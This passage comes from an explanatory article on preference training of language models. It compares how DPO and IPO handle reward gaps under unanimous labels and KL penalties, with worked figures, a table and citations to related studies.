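The labels are the same in every row. A penalty on large gaps stops the gap from growing, but the size at which it stops depends on the penalty. If the program adds λΔ²/2 to the quantity it minimizes, the gap Δ settles at 1.6 when λ is 0.1 and at 5.2 when λ is 0.001.

Two unanimous pairs can also end up with different gaps for reasons unrelated to preference. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of each update depends on how differently the reward model represents the two answers. If training changes only the model's last layer, the gap for a pair whose representations are ten times as far apart grows 100 times as fast at first. Two answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug may have similar representations because almost all their words are the same, while two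 harmless answers in different styles may be far apart. The model could then learn a small gap for the dangerous error and a large one for the difference in style.

### When the penalty stops working

Developers usually penalize a language model for moving away from its original behavior. If τ is the strength of this penalty, the best model under the usual training objective multiplies the original odds of giving the worse answer instead of the better one by exp(−Δ/τ). Starting from even odds, a gap Δ of 2 lowers the probability of the worse answer to 12% when τ is 1, but only to 45% when τ is 10. An infinite gap lowers it to zero however strong the penalty is.

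Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that DPO is prone to overfitting because unanimous labels push it toward an infinite reward gap between two answers. Labels can be unanimous even when annotators aren't perfectly consistent. If annotators prefer an answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favor it about half the time. Ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable because it trains a separate reward model, which usually learns a finite gap. Azar and colleagues therefore consider the reward model's imperfect fit useful, and think DPO loses this protection by skipping that model.

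They propose an alternative called identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed, finite difference between the two answers. With two answers that the original model gives equally often, and annotators who always prefer one of them, IPO gives that answer with these probabilities:

| Penalty τ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

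Azar and colleagues ran a small simulation with three answers and one label for each pair, where all the labels fit a single ranking. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO moved towards always giving the top answer. IPO instead stayed close to the original model when the penalty was strong. They didn't test either method on language models.

A later survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), still describes DPO as prone to overfitting and says IPO's fixed target prevents it. Another survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), reports that a version of IPO that collects new comparisons during training is equivalent to a form of Nash learning.

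But IPO doesn't recover the strength of a preference. For every labeled pair, its target is the same change in the log-odds between the two answers, 1/(2τ), whether the preferred answer corrects a dose or a spelling. A developer who wants a larger target for the dose has to set it using other information, such as a rating or a price.
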